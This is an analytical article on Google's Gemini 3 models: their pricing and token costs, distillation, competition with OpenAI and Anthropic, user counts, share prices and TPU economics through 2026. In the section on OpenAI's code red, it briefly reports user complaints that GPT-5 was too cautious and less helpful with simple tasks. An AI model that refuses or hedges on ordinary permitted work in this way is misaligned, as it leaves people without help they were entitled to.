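Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes another form, in which the large model writes out its reasoning on many problems and the small model learns to imitate it. The large model may have needed many attempts to find a good solution, but the small model only has to learn from the successful attempt.

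Distillation alone would not normally make a student model better than its teacher. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's work with developers, attributed Flash's wins over Pro to newer post-training. According to TBPN Digest's *Google's Logan Kilpatrick on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025), a summary of an interview, Flash had about a month of improvements that were not ready when Google released Pro.

Some of that month probably went into reinforcement learning, though Google has not said how much. A smaller model needs less compute to run, so it can make more practice attempts with the same amount of compute. Extra practice would fit the results in the table, where Flash did best on programming and puzzles and worst on exams that demand specialist knowledge, but Flash's high accuracy on AA-Omniscience's factual questions does not fit this explanation.

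Epoch AI also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If Google distilled Flash, the one-point gap on Epoch AI's index may understate the difference users would notice.

### What one request cost

Take a request with 10,000 input tokens, about 7,500 words, and 2,000 output tokens, including the model's reasoning. With Gemini 3 Pro it cost

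10,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $12/1,000,000 = $0.020 + $0.024 = 4.4 cents

The same calculation uses prices from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* for Google's other models and from The Decoder for rival models.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 6.0 cents |
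| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14.00 | 4.6 cents |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | 4.4 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 | $10.00 | 3.3 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | 1.1 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | 0.8 cents |

A developer who moved from the old Flash to the new one paid 38% more for this request. But a developer who had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro could switch to the new Flash, a better model, for a third of the price.

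Flash's price advantage was even larger for long requests, because Google charged $4 and $18 for Pro above 200,000 input tokens but did not raise the price of Flash. *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* (Kilpatrick, 2025) also lists discounts of 90% on input that a developer sends repeatedly and 50% on work that can wait.

### Why the price of a token misleads

The example assumes that every model writes 2,000 tokens. In practice, one model may reason at greater length than another, and the customer pays for all of it. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the cost of running its entire index on each model.

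Flash's tokens cost a quarter as much as Pro's, but Artificial Analysis found that running the index on Flash cost half as much, so Flash must have used about twice as many tokens. If it also wrote twice as much in the example, the request would cost 1.7 cents, or 39% of Pro's price instead of 25%. Flash was faster, producing 218 tokens a second to Pro's 128, but it would still have needed slightly longer than Pro to write twice as much.

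Google reported that Flash used 30% fewer tokens than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it measured typical traffic, most of it presumably easy requests, while Artificial Analysis's index consists of hard problems. Google also says that Flash may think longer about complex tasks. A business that uses Flash to sort customer emails would probably see token use closer to Google's figure, while one that uses it to solve physics problems would probably see use closer to Artificial Analysis's.

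The previous generation of Flash was a more extreme case. According to The Decoder's *Gemini Flash 2.5 becomes 150 times more expensive for reasoning tasks*, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many tokens as Gemini 2.0 Flash when it reasoned, and each output token cost $3.50 per million instead of $0.40:

17 × (3.50 / 0.40) ≈ 149

Someone who looked only at the price list would have expected an increase of about nine times.

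Token prices can also overstate how much more a new model costs to run. Gemini 3 Pro's input tokens cost 60% more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's and its output tokens 20% more, but Artificial Analysis spent only 12% more to run its index because the newer model used fewer tokens.

### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI has measured how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper. It tracked the price per token of the cheapest models that could match leading models' scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The fastest falls were also the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

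Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. The rate depends a good deal on the method, even for a single benchmark. Based on those two prices alone, the fall is about 26-fold a year, but Epoch AI gets 40 because it fits a line through all the models in between.

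This study has the weakness described above, since it compares prices per token and ignores how many tokens each model uses. In February 2026 Epoch AI acknowledged this and gave a more cautious estimate, that the total cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In one of its examples, from FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 on a low setting used 5 million to do the same that December. The number of tokens fell by a factor of almost nine, but each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so the cost fell only threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

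Flash is roughly in line with this. It launched almost nine months after Gemini 2.5 Pro at a third of the price, a fall of a little over fourfold a year if both models use the same number of tokens. The fall for equal ability would be larger, because Flash was the better model. Flash also came out only 29 days after Gemini 3 Pro at a quarter of its price, but that gap reflects how Google divides its range more than the speed of progress.

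Better chips explain only a small part of the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If the cost of a given level of ability falls fivefold in a year, the remaining factor of about 3.4 must come from other sources, such as smaller models, shorter reasoning, more efficient software or lower profit margins.

### Prices through 2026

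Google tripled the price of Flash in May 2026. These are its list prices since then, with the cost of the same example request:

| Model | Release | Input | Output | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | $0.50 | $3.00 | 1.1 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | $1.50 | $9.00 | 3.3 cents |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | $1.50 | $7.50 | 3.0 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | $0.30 | $2.50 | 0.8 cents |
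| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November 2026 | $1.50 | $7.50 | 3.0 cents |

The real increase in May was larger than threefold. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, compared what Artificial Analysis had spent running its index on each model. The index by then used a different set of tests than in December. Running it cost $278 for Gemini 3 Flash, $892 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1,552 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new Flash was 74% more expensive to run than Google's best Pro model, although its tokens were cheaper.

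According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash wrote almost the same amount, 73 million and 72 million tokens, so longer answers don't explain the higher cost. At list prices, that output cost $657 and $216, which leaves about $895 and $62 of the totals for input. Tripling the input price would have raised the $62 only to $186, so the newer model must have read nearly five times as many input tokens, or more if discounts for repeated input applied.

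Artificial Analysis attributes most of this to agents taking more steps. An agent usually sends the whole history of its work back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a job with 10 steps uses

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 input tokens

and one with 20 steps uses 420,000. Twice as many steps cost almost four times as much input.

Customers did get a better model for the money. It scored nine points higher on the index, improved most on agent tasks, and had a hallucination rate of 61%. But *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* concluded that the name "Flash" no longer implied a clear cost advantage for agents.

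In July Google cut the output price with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) found it no more capable than 3.5 Flash but twice as fast at finishing a task. The cheaper Flash-Lite, released the same day, cost the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash had in 2025. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* reports that Flash-Lite beat Gemini 3 Flash by 54.2% to 49.6% on SWE-Bench Pro and by 74.0% to 65.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. At least on those tasks, the price of Gemini 3 Flash's level of ability fell from 1.1 cents in December to 0.8 cents seven months later.

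Google's rivals also raised prices in the spring. The Decoder estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more to run than its predecessor because it used more tokens, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 50 to 90% more even though it used fewer.

Competition then pushed prices down. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. Willison (2026) noted that this was less than Google charged for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) linked the cuts to customers switching to cheaper Chinese models.

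By November OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all cost $0.10 and $0.50 for shorter prompts, or 0.2 cents for the example request. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google uses for its free app and for Search, costs 15 times as much. Although the first three had the same token prices, their costs per task differed. In figures from Artificial Analysis that Willison reproduces, an average task at each model's highest listed setting cost $0.10 with Luna, $0.14 with Ember and $0.25 with Haiku. Ember scored highest of the three.

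The strongest models remain far more expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8 and $40, a fifth less than the models they replaced. The example request costs 16 cents with either model. With Gemini 4 Carbon, it cost 4 cents until Google's introductory discount expired at the end of November, and it now costs 8 cents.

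## The claim that Google had overtaken OpenAI

By the time Google released Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December 2025, many commentators had concluded that the company had overtaken OpenAI. They could have meant that Google had the better model, the more widely used chatbot, the stronger business or the better prospects. For about three weeks, Google did have the better model by most measures. But ChatGPT still had many more users, and one estimate of sales to businesses put Google third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

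### Altman's first memo and the praise for Gemini 3

Before Gemini 3 came out, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in an internal memo that Google's progress could create "temporary economic headwinds" and that he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". Palazzolo (2025) reported on the memo on 20 November in *OpenAI CEO Warns of ‘Headwinds’ From Resurgent Google*. OpenAI's researchers had heard about a new Google model that seemed to have leapfrogged theirs in the way it was developed. Altman wrote that OpenAI was catching up fast.

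Palazzolo, who broke the story, dates this memo to October, before the release. It therefore reflects what OpenAI had heard about Google's work, and cannot be evidence of how customers responded to Gemini 3. Later accounts often treat the memo as a reaction to the release. Goldman dates it to late November, and The Daily Upside's *Behind Sam Altman’s ‘Code Red’ Response to OpenAI Competitors’ Gains* places it at the model's launch.

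Public praise began on 18 November, and Altman himself congratulated Google on what "looks like a great model". The most quoted convert was Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who wrote on 23 November that he had used ChatGPT every day for three years, had just spent two hours on Gemini 3 and was "not going back". That was a short trial, but *‘I’m not going back’* (Smith, 2025) points out that Salesforce had expanded a partnership with OpenAI only a month earlier, so Benioff had little commercial reason to criticise ChatGPT.

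Other verdicts were more cautious than the headlines. Andrej Karpathy called Gemini 3 "clearly a tier 1 LLM", which puts it among the best models but not above them. *Markets wipe $250 billion off Nvidia as they digest Google's revenge* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that the investment firm D.A. Davidson considered it the "current state of the art", while Bank of America wrote of "another positive step" towards closing a perceived gap with rivals. In *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'*, Bergen and Purnell (2025) quote a Forrester analyst as saying that Google was "back in the game", which does not necessarily mean it was in the lead.

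The independent tests support the claim that Gemini 3 Pro was better than GPT-5.1, though on most of them another model caught up within 23 days. They give less support to the claim that Google led all its competitors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3 Pro and said it did better on several tests of coding and computer use, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) notes. Claude Opus 4.5 also did better on coding in Epoch AI's own run of SWE-bench Verified.

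### The code red

In his second memo, sent on Monday 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" and wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". According to SiliconANGLE, he wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. He moved staff from other projects, and the people responsible for improving ChatGPT had to attend a daily progress meeting (PC Gamer's *'I expect the vibes out there to be rough for a bit'*).

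OpenAI postponed several projects to make room for this work. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

The code red is better evidence of concern than the first memo because the delays had a financial cost. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that OpenAI was counting on advertising and shopping for revenue and hoped to break even by 2030.

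But OpenAI had declared code reds before. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that its leaders did so when they wanted everyone to concentrate on one thing. Kahn and colleagues report that earlier ones dealt with threats from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and from Anthropic's Claude. According to Windows Central, Altman said that they usually lasted six to eight weeks. OpenAI planned eight weeks for this one because of the holidays, and meant to end it in late January with a second large product update.

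OpenAI's "code red" was also a response to problems with ChatGPT itself. The company's internal urgency scale ran from yellow through orange to red, and it had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality. Users had complained that GPT-5 was colder, too cautious and less helpful with simple tasks.

On 11 December Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had "less of an impact on our metrics than we feared" (The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push*). He was promoting a new model that day, so he had good reason to sound calm. But the remark confirms that OpenAI had feared a larger loss.

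### GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's unreleased models

The code red cannot have produced the new model, GPT-5.2, which the press presented as the answer to Gemini 3. Fortune (2025) reports that companies such as the legal start-up Harvey and the file-management firm Box had been testing it for several weeks. OpenAI must therefore have largely finished it in November. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, said that the company had worked on it for many months, and that the code red had helped with the release but had not determined its date.

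Chen had hinted at such a model in an interview recorded a few days after Gemini 3 came out. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he called Gemini 3 "a pretty good model" and said that OpenAI had internal models that "perform at the level of Gemini 3", which he was confident it would release soon. He also argued that releasing a small update to get ahead of a competitor for a few weeks was not a sustainable way to do research. The interview came out on 1 December, the same day Altman promised staff that OpenAI would release a model better than Gemini 3 the following week.

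Nobody outside OpenAI could check Chen's claim at the time, but it soon looked accurate when GPT-5.2 matched Gemini 3 Pro on both Epoch AI's and Artificial Analysis's indexes. But comparing OpenAI's unreleased models with Google's public one was not quite fair, because Google presumably had newer models in development too. Outsiders can only tell who leads among released models.

OpenAI's own figures showed a larger lead. On GDPval, its test of professional work, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, against 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures count ties, which probably explains why Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at only 40% on the same test. GPT-5.2 also scored 55.6% on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, about 12 points more than Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI emphasised office work and programming, two of the areas where Gemini 3 Pro had been weakest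 against its rivals.

### Users of Gemini and ChatGPT

In the autumn of 2025, Google reported 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app, and OpenAI reported over 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT. These figures are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once in October counts as a user for that month but for only one of its weeks.

Everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week also used it in that month, so its monthly total must have been at least as high as its weekly total of 800 million. That is at least 150 million more monthly users than Gemini had, provided the two companies counted people in similar ways.

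The gap in weekly users was probably larger. Suppose half of Gemini's monthly users opened the app every week and the other half only once a month. The number in an average week would then be

325 million + 325 million / 4.3 ≈ 400 million

or half of ChatGPT's. If nine in ten came every week, the result would be about 600 million. The true share is unknown, but no assumption can raise Gemini's weekly total above 650 million.

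Data from other companies also put ChatGPT ahead. SimilarWeb estimates visits to websites, and Sensor Tower tracks mobile apps.

| Measure | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits, November 2025 (SimilarWeb, preliminary) | 1.35 billion | 5.84 billion |
| App downloads, October 2025 (Sensor Tower) | 73 million | 93 million |

Gemini was growing faster than ChatGPT. Its website visits rose 14% from October to November, while ChatGPT's fell roughly 2.6% from about 6 billion, a drop that Kahn and colleagues mention as the second monthly decline of the year. But November is 3.2% shorter than October, so ChatGPT's daily visits may not have fallen. Gemini's daily visits grew by about 18%.

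Website visits exclude use of the phone apps and of Gemini in Google Search. Downloads show how many people try an app, not how many keep using it. According to other Sensor Tower data reported by Gizmodo, ChatGPT had lost about 3% of its market share in recent months, and Gemini's use had risen sharply since August.

Most of the evidence for Gemini's growth comes from before Gemini 3. The app went from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, an increase of 44%. The image model Nano Banana, which came out in August and became very popular, is a more likely cause of that increase than Gemini 3. The November website figures include only 13 days when Gemini 3 was available.

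### Business customers and money

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm quoted by Kahn and colleagues, estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market for AI in large organisations, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI had lost a good deal of its share and Google had gained some, but Google was still third.

OpenAI disputed the estimate because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. It also pointed out that over a million businesses used OpenAI's tools, but that figure does not measure how much they spent. Menlo's investment is a good reason to doubt the size of Anthropic's lead, but a weaker reason to doubt that OpenAI was ahead of Google, since Menlo had no obvious interest in the order of those two.

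Other evidence also suggests that Anthropic, rather than Google, had overtaken OpenAI among business customers in 2025. Palazzolo reported that Anthropic looked likely to earn more than OpenAI that year from selling access to its models to developers and businesses. Fortune wrote that by some figures Claude also had a larger share of the coding market than OpenAI. In the same article, Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, the analyst who called Google a sleeping giant that was now "fully awake", said that Google lagged behind Microsoft and Anthropic in adoption by businesses.

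Google as a whole company had been far stronger than OpenAI since long before Gemini 3. According to Palazzolo, Google generated more than $70 billion over four quarters in free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment. OpenAI expected $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and projected that it would use up more than $100 billion in the coming years.

The Daily Upside adds that OpenAI expected an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, equal to 75% of its revenue, which implies revenue of about $99 billion. HSBC analysts calculated that even with $200 billion of revenue by 2030, OpenAI would have to find another $207 billion. Anthropic forecast that it would break even in 2028. These forecasts explain why losing even some ChatGPT subscribers would worry OpenAI's investors, but they provide little evidence about whether Gemini 3 had taken any.

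### What share prices showed

Investors seemed to agree that Google was winning. The value of its parent company, Alphabet, rose by a third in four months:

| Date | Alphabet's market value |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Reaches $3 trillion |
| 21 November 2025 | $3.6 trillion, passing Microsoft at $3.5 trillion |
| 7 January 2026 | Passes Apple for the first time since 2019 |
| 12 January 2026 | Reaches $4 trillion, second only to Nvidia |

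The September figure comes from Fortune (2025), the November ones from Parameter, and the January dates from Reuters' *Alphabet hits $4 trillion valuation as AI refocus lifts sentiment* (2026). Alphabet had last been worth more than Microsoft in August 2018.

Nvidia makes the chips that most of Google's rivals use. On 25 November its shares fell by as much as 5.5%, cutting its market value by $243 billion, before partly recovering. The Irish Times' *Nvidia shares tumble on signs Google gaining upper hand in AI* (2025) attributed the fall to fears that Google was gaining ground. The gap between Nvidia's and Google's market values shrank to its narrowest since April, according to Opening Bell Daily. But by early December Nvidia's shares were only 1.2% below their price on the day Google released Gemini 3, and in January it was still the most valuable company in the world.

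The timing shows that the model explains only part of the rise in Alphabet's shares. They were up 59% for 2025 by 21 November, three days after the release, according to Parameter, and ended the year up a little over 65%, according to The Edge Singapore. About nine-tenths of the year's rise had therefore happened by 21 November.

Alphabet had plenty of other good news. Warren Buffett's company had bought a $4.9 billion stake in it, and Google had avoided a break-up in an American monopoly case. Nvidia's shares fell on 25 November after a report that Meta might use Google's chips. Semafor's *Alphabet joins $4 trillion club* (2026) reports that Alphabet's value reached $4 trillion on the day Apple was reported to have picked Gemini to run its assistant, Siri.

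Apple's decision is better evidence about the model than the share price is. Apple had already built ChatGPT into the iPhone through a partnership with OpenAI, so it could compare the two companies' models. Price and other terms must have affected the decision too.

A share price reflects what investors expect a whole company to earn, and most of Alphabet's income came from advertising. The price can rise because a model is good, because a court case ended well, or because investors had been too pessimistic. Alphabet's shares rose 11% in the five trading days to 25 November. On a value of $3.5 trillion, that is about $385 billion, over three-quarters of OpenAI's recent $500 billion valuation. A better chatbot alone was probably not worth that much.

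OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so investors sold shares in companies connected with it. SoftBank, one of its largest backers, fell to a two-month low. Oracle, which had close ties to OpenAI, fell over 10% in five days and over 30% in a month. It had therefore lost about 22% before those five days, and Gemini 3 can hardly have caused that earlier drop.

Axios' *Alphabet is Wall Street's AI darling* (2026) called Alphabet king of the AI market, "for now". Ben Reitzes of Melius Research said investors were terrified that Alphabet would win, while Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein thought the market cared too much about whether Google's chips or Nvidia's came out ahead, since demand was high enough for both (Oninvest's *Nvidia responded to the threat from Google that collapsed the stock*).

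### The argument about Google's prospects

Even people who doubted that Google was ahead often thought it soon would be. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) described Gemini as the real threat to OpenAI because Google had the money, data and chips to compete on a different level. Google had all of these before November, so they cannot explain why opinion changed so quickly.

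The new element was pre-training, the first stage of training, which many researchers had thought could yield little further improvement. Google said it had improved both pre-training and the later stages. The Information argued that this should worry OpenAI in particular, because OpenAI had recently struggled with pre-training, which many researchers believe helps a model cope with unfamiliar subjects. Kahn and colleagues mention rumours that many of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced models no better than earlier ones.

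If those rumours were true, Google had found something that OpenAI could not yet copy, which would be more serious than losing a few points on a benchmark. Chen replied that OpenAI had spent half a year rebuilding this part of its work and could now compete with Gemini 3 "easily on pre-training". Neither company published enough about its training for outsiders to judge. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 included improvements in pre-training, and the quick recovery in OpenAI's scores suggests that any gap was small or brief.

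The main counterargument was that habit would keep people using ChatGPT. Abram Brown, an editor at The Information, wrote in a newsletter titled "Maybe Google Does Win It All" that OpenAI seemed to have fallen behind. Yet he was reluctant to leave ChatGPT because he had spent so long teaching it his tastes, and he expected many other users to stay for the same reason. Altman had made a similar point in his first memo, writing that "ChatGPT is AI to most people".

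The starkest forecast came from a former OpenAI researcher, who told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, it would basically kill OpenAI's business of selling access to its models. Google might also destroy the subscription business, the researcher said, by giving Gemini away. Google led for only a few weeks in 2025, so events have not really tested the forecast. But it rested on the assumption that one company could stay ahead, and no company has so far done so for long.

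### One year later

Both chatbots' user numbers have grown by about half. According to PPC Land, Alphabet said on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, 54% more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September, gives 1.2 billion weekly users, 50% more than the 800 million of October 2025. One figure is still monthly and the other weekly, and OpenAI's new figure covers all its products, so its growth may be slightly overstated. Since a monthly total cannot be lower than a weekly one, OpenAI still has more users on either measure, despite Gemini's rapid gains in 2025.

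Which company has the best model now depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, and Epoch AI reported soon afterwards that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Arena's text ranking.

The sceptics of 2025 were right that Anthropic led in programming. Claude Code was well ahead of Codex and Antigravity in JetBrains' summer survey. The Information reported in 2026 that Google had suddenly lost several senior researchers and reorganised a special coding team as it struggled to catch up with Anthropic.

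## What Google's scale contributed

Gemini 3 revived an old argument about why Google ought to win at AI. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion* quotes Sundar Pichai crediting a "full stack approach to AI" in October 2025, meaning that Google owns every layer of the business from chips to apps. The argument makes four claims:

- Google designs its own AI chips, so computing power costs it less.
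- It runs its own data centres, so it can add capacity without relying on another company's cloud.
- It pays for both out of existing profits, while OpenAI has to raise money.
- It owns Search, Android and other products with billions of users, so a new model has an audience as soon as it is ready.

Together, these advantages should let Google train larger models, run them more cheaply and release them everywhere at once. Most of these claims were true in November 2025, but it is much harder to show that the advantages made Gemini 3 Pro better than its rivals.

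### How a TPU differs from a graphics processor

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying long lists of numbers by the model's parameters and adding up the products. Most AI companies do this on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for drawing images. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that a GPU performs thousands of calculations at once but has to fetch the numbers for each one from memory on the chip and store the result there. This memory access limits its speed.

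A TPU avoids storing many intermediate results by wiring its multipliers together in a grid, called a systolic array. The chip first loads one parameter into each position and then sends the inputs through. Each unit multiplies its input by its parameter, adds the product to the total from the previous unit, and passes the new total on. If three connected units hold the parameters 2, 5 and 1 and receive the inputs 3, 4 and 6, the first passes on 6, the second adds 20 and passes on 26, and the third adds 6 to get 32. The chip never has to store the 6 or the 26. In recent TPUs, each grid has 65,536 multipliers, arranged 256 by 256.

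A TPU is less flexible and cannot run a word processor or process a bank's transactions. Google's explanation also overstates the difference from Nvidia's AI chips, which have had special units for matrix multiplication since 2017.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so the connections between them matter too. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) describes how Google links up to 9,216 Ironwood-generation chips in one network, with each chip connected to six neighbours. Nvidia's comparable systems link 72. Google can also reroute connections around a faulty group of chips. The largest networks are more prone to interruptions, so most jobs use only part of one.

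### What the chips cost

Patel and colleagues write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research to investors. They estimated that owning and running an Ironwood chip cost Google about 44% less than Nvidia's GB200, and that an outside customer could rent one for up to 30% less. Ironwood's top speed was about 10% lower. The cost of the same amount of peak computing, compared with the GB200, was therefore

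- for Google: 0.56 / 0.90 ≈ 0.62, or 38% less
- for an outside customer: 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78, or 22% less

Much of the saving comes from paying a smaller profit margin. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia sells its systems for about four times what they cost to make. Google pays a much smaller margin to Broadcom, which helps design the TPU.

Patel and colleagues assume, as a rule of thumb, that Nvidia's chips run at 30% of their top speed during training, and they think Google might reach 40% on TPUs. That would make useful computing 62% cheaper for Google than on Nvidia's newer GB300, though this estimate depends on the 40% figure, which is an informed guess. If Google reached only 15%, the advantage would disappear.

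In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, published by SemiAnalysis in September 2026, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan measured the cost of running the Chinese model Qwen3.5 on Ironwood and two Nvidia chips. At 100 tokens a second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300. Nvidia did better when the model used less precise numbers, which Ironwood cannot process directly. Nvidia's large GB300 systems also gave about 30% better value at medium response times, using a technique that the TPU's public software did not yet fully support.

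Google's engineers helped tune the TPU software for these tests, and the dollar figures depend on SemiAnalysis's model of each chip's hourly cost. Still, the measurements are consistent with the firm's earlier estimate that TPUs are cheaper for many jobs.

A rival could apparently get most of this cost advantage by buying TPUs. In the setting that suited Ironwood best, it produced 50.4% more tokens per dollar than the B200 for an outside buyer and 76.7% more for Google. Google's cost per token was therefore about 85% of the buyer's (1.504 / 1.767).

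Both studies concern Ironwood, and Google has not said which generation of TPU it used to train Gemini 3 Pro.

### Anthropic's order and Nvidia's reply

Outside demand is better evidence of the chips' value than an analyst's model because customers risk their own money. On 23 October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. It expected the deal to provide well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) called this Anthropic's largest expansion of its TPU use so far. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic would buy 400,000 of the chips for about $10 billion and rent the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion.

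Anthropic had used TPUs for years and knew their weaknesses. But Google is one of its investors, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it also trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs.

A month after the Anthropic deal, The Information reported that Meta was in talks to spend billions on TPUs (cited in Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Google AI Chip Rivalry Escalates on Report of Meta Talks*, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware, Meta planned to rent TPUs first and start buying them in 2027.

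Nvidia replied publicly on 25 November in a post saying it was "delighted by Google's success" and "a generation ahead of the industry" (Fortune, 2025). The company argued that its chips run every AI model and are more versatile than chips built for particular tasks. Versatility is an advantage for customers whose needs may change, but Nvidia did not address cost in the post.

Google's TPU may even have lowered computing costs for OpenAI, its main competitor. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI cut the cost of its Nvidia chips by about 30% without deploying any TPUs, because Nvidia offered to invest in OpenAI to keep its business.

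### Limits on Google's own capacity

Patel and colleagues report that even with its own data centres, Google could not install TPUs as fast as it wanted, mainly for lack of electrical power. Other cloud companies rented additional buildings more quickly, while Google could take up to three years to agree a contract with a new supplier. To get around this, Google promised to cover the rent of Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, if Fluidstack could not pay. Some TPUs therefore run in buildings that belong to other companies.

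Google also depends on outside factories. ServerNews' *Google заказала у Intel изготовление 3 млн TPU* (2026) relays a report that Google ordered more than three million TPUs from Intel for 2028 because demand had outgrown TSMC's capacity. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most advanced chips, including Nvidia's.

### What Google said about pre-training

Cheap chips could have improved Gemini 3 Pro most directly by letting Google train a larger model for longer. In a launch-day post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, credited better pre-training and post-training for the model's results. He rejected the popular belief that more pre-training no longer brought much improvement, writing that there were "[n]o walls in sight" and that the gap between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 was "as big as we've ever seen".

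Kellogg concluded from this and from the model's recall of facts that Gemini 3 was much larger than its predecessor. At least one other commentator assumed that the two were the same size. Vinyals had not compared their sizes. Better pre-training can mean a bigger model, more text, cleaner text or a more efficient method, and for post-training Vinyals mentioned "algorithmic progress". The model card credits changes to the architecture. Google therefore gives research at least as much credit as size in its explanations.

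Two missing numbers prevent outsiders from checking. A common estimate of the computation needed for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that process each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Google has not disclosed how many parameters (N) Gemini 3 Pro has or how many tokens it was trained on (D), and OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed these figures for their competing models.

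The scores alone are not enough to work out how much computation Google used, because a better method has much the same effect as more computation. Suppose that Gemini 3 Pro did as well as the old method would have done with eight times the computation. Google might have used eight times as much with the old method, or twice as much with a method four times as efficient. The benchmark results would be the same, but in the second case most of the improvement would come from Google's researchers rather than its data centres.

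Patel and colleagues offered indirect evidence that hardware mattered. They wrote that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pre-training run for a widely released new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024, while Google had completed one using its TPUs. But a poor research decision can make a training run fail as easily as the chips can.

### Distribution and the agreement with Apple

Hassabis and colleagues announced that Google was "shipping Gemini at the scale of Google", but on the first day only paying American users could choose the new model in Search. Google also builds Gemini into Android phones and Workspace, its package of email and office programs. Bundling puts a model in front of people who never chose it, so its reach is weak evidence of whether they would prefer it to ChatGPT.

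Cost is one reason for a gradual release. If Google gave one billion answers a day and each cost 4.4 cents, the list price of a typical request to Gemini 3 Pro, the bill would be

1,000,000,000 × $0.044 × 365 ≈ $16 billion a year

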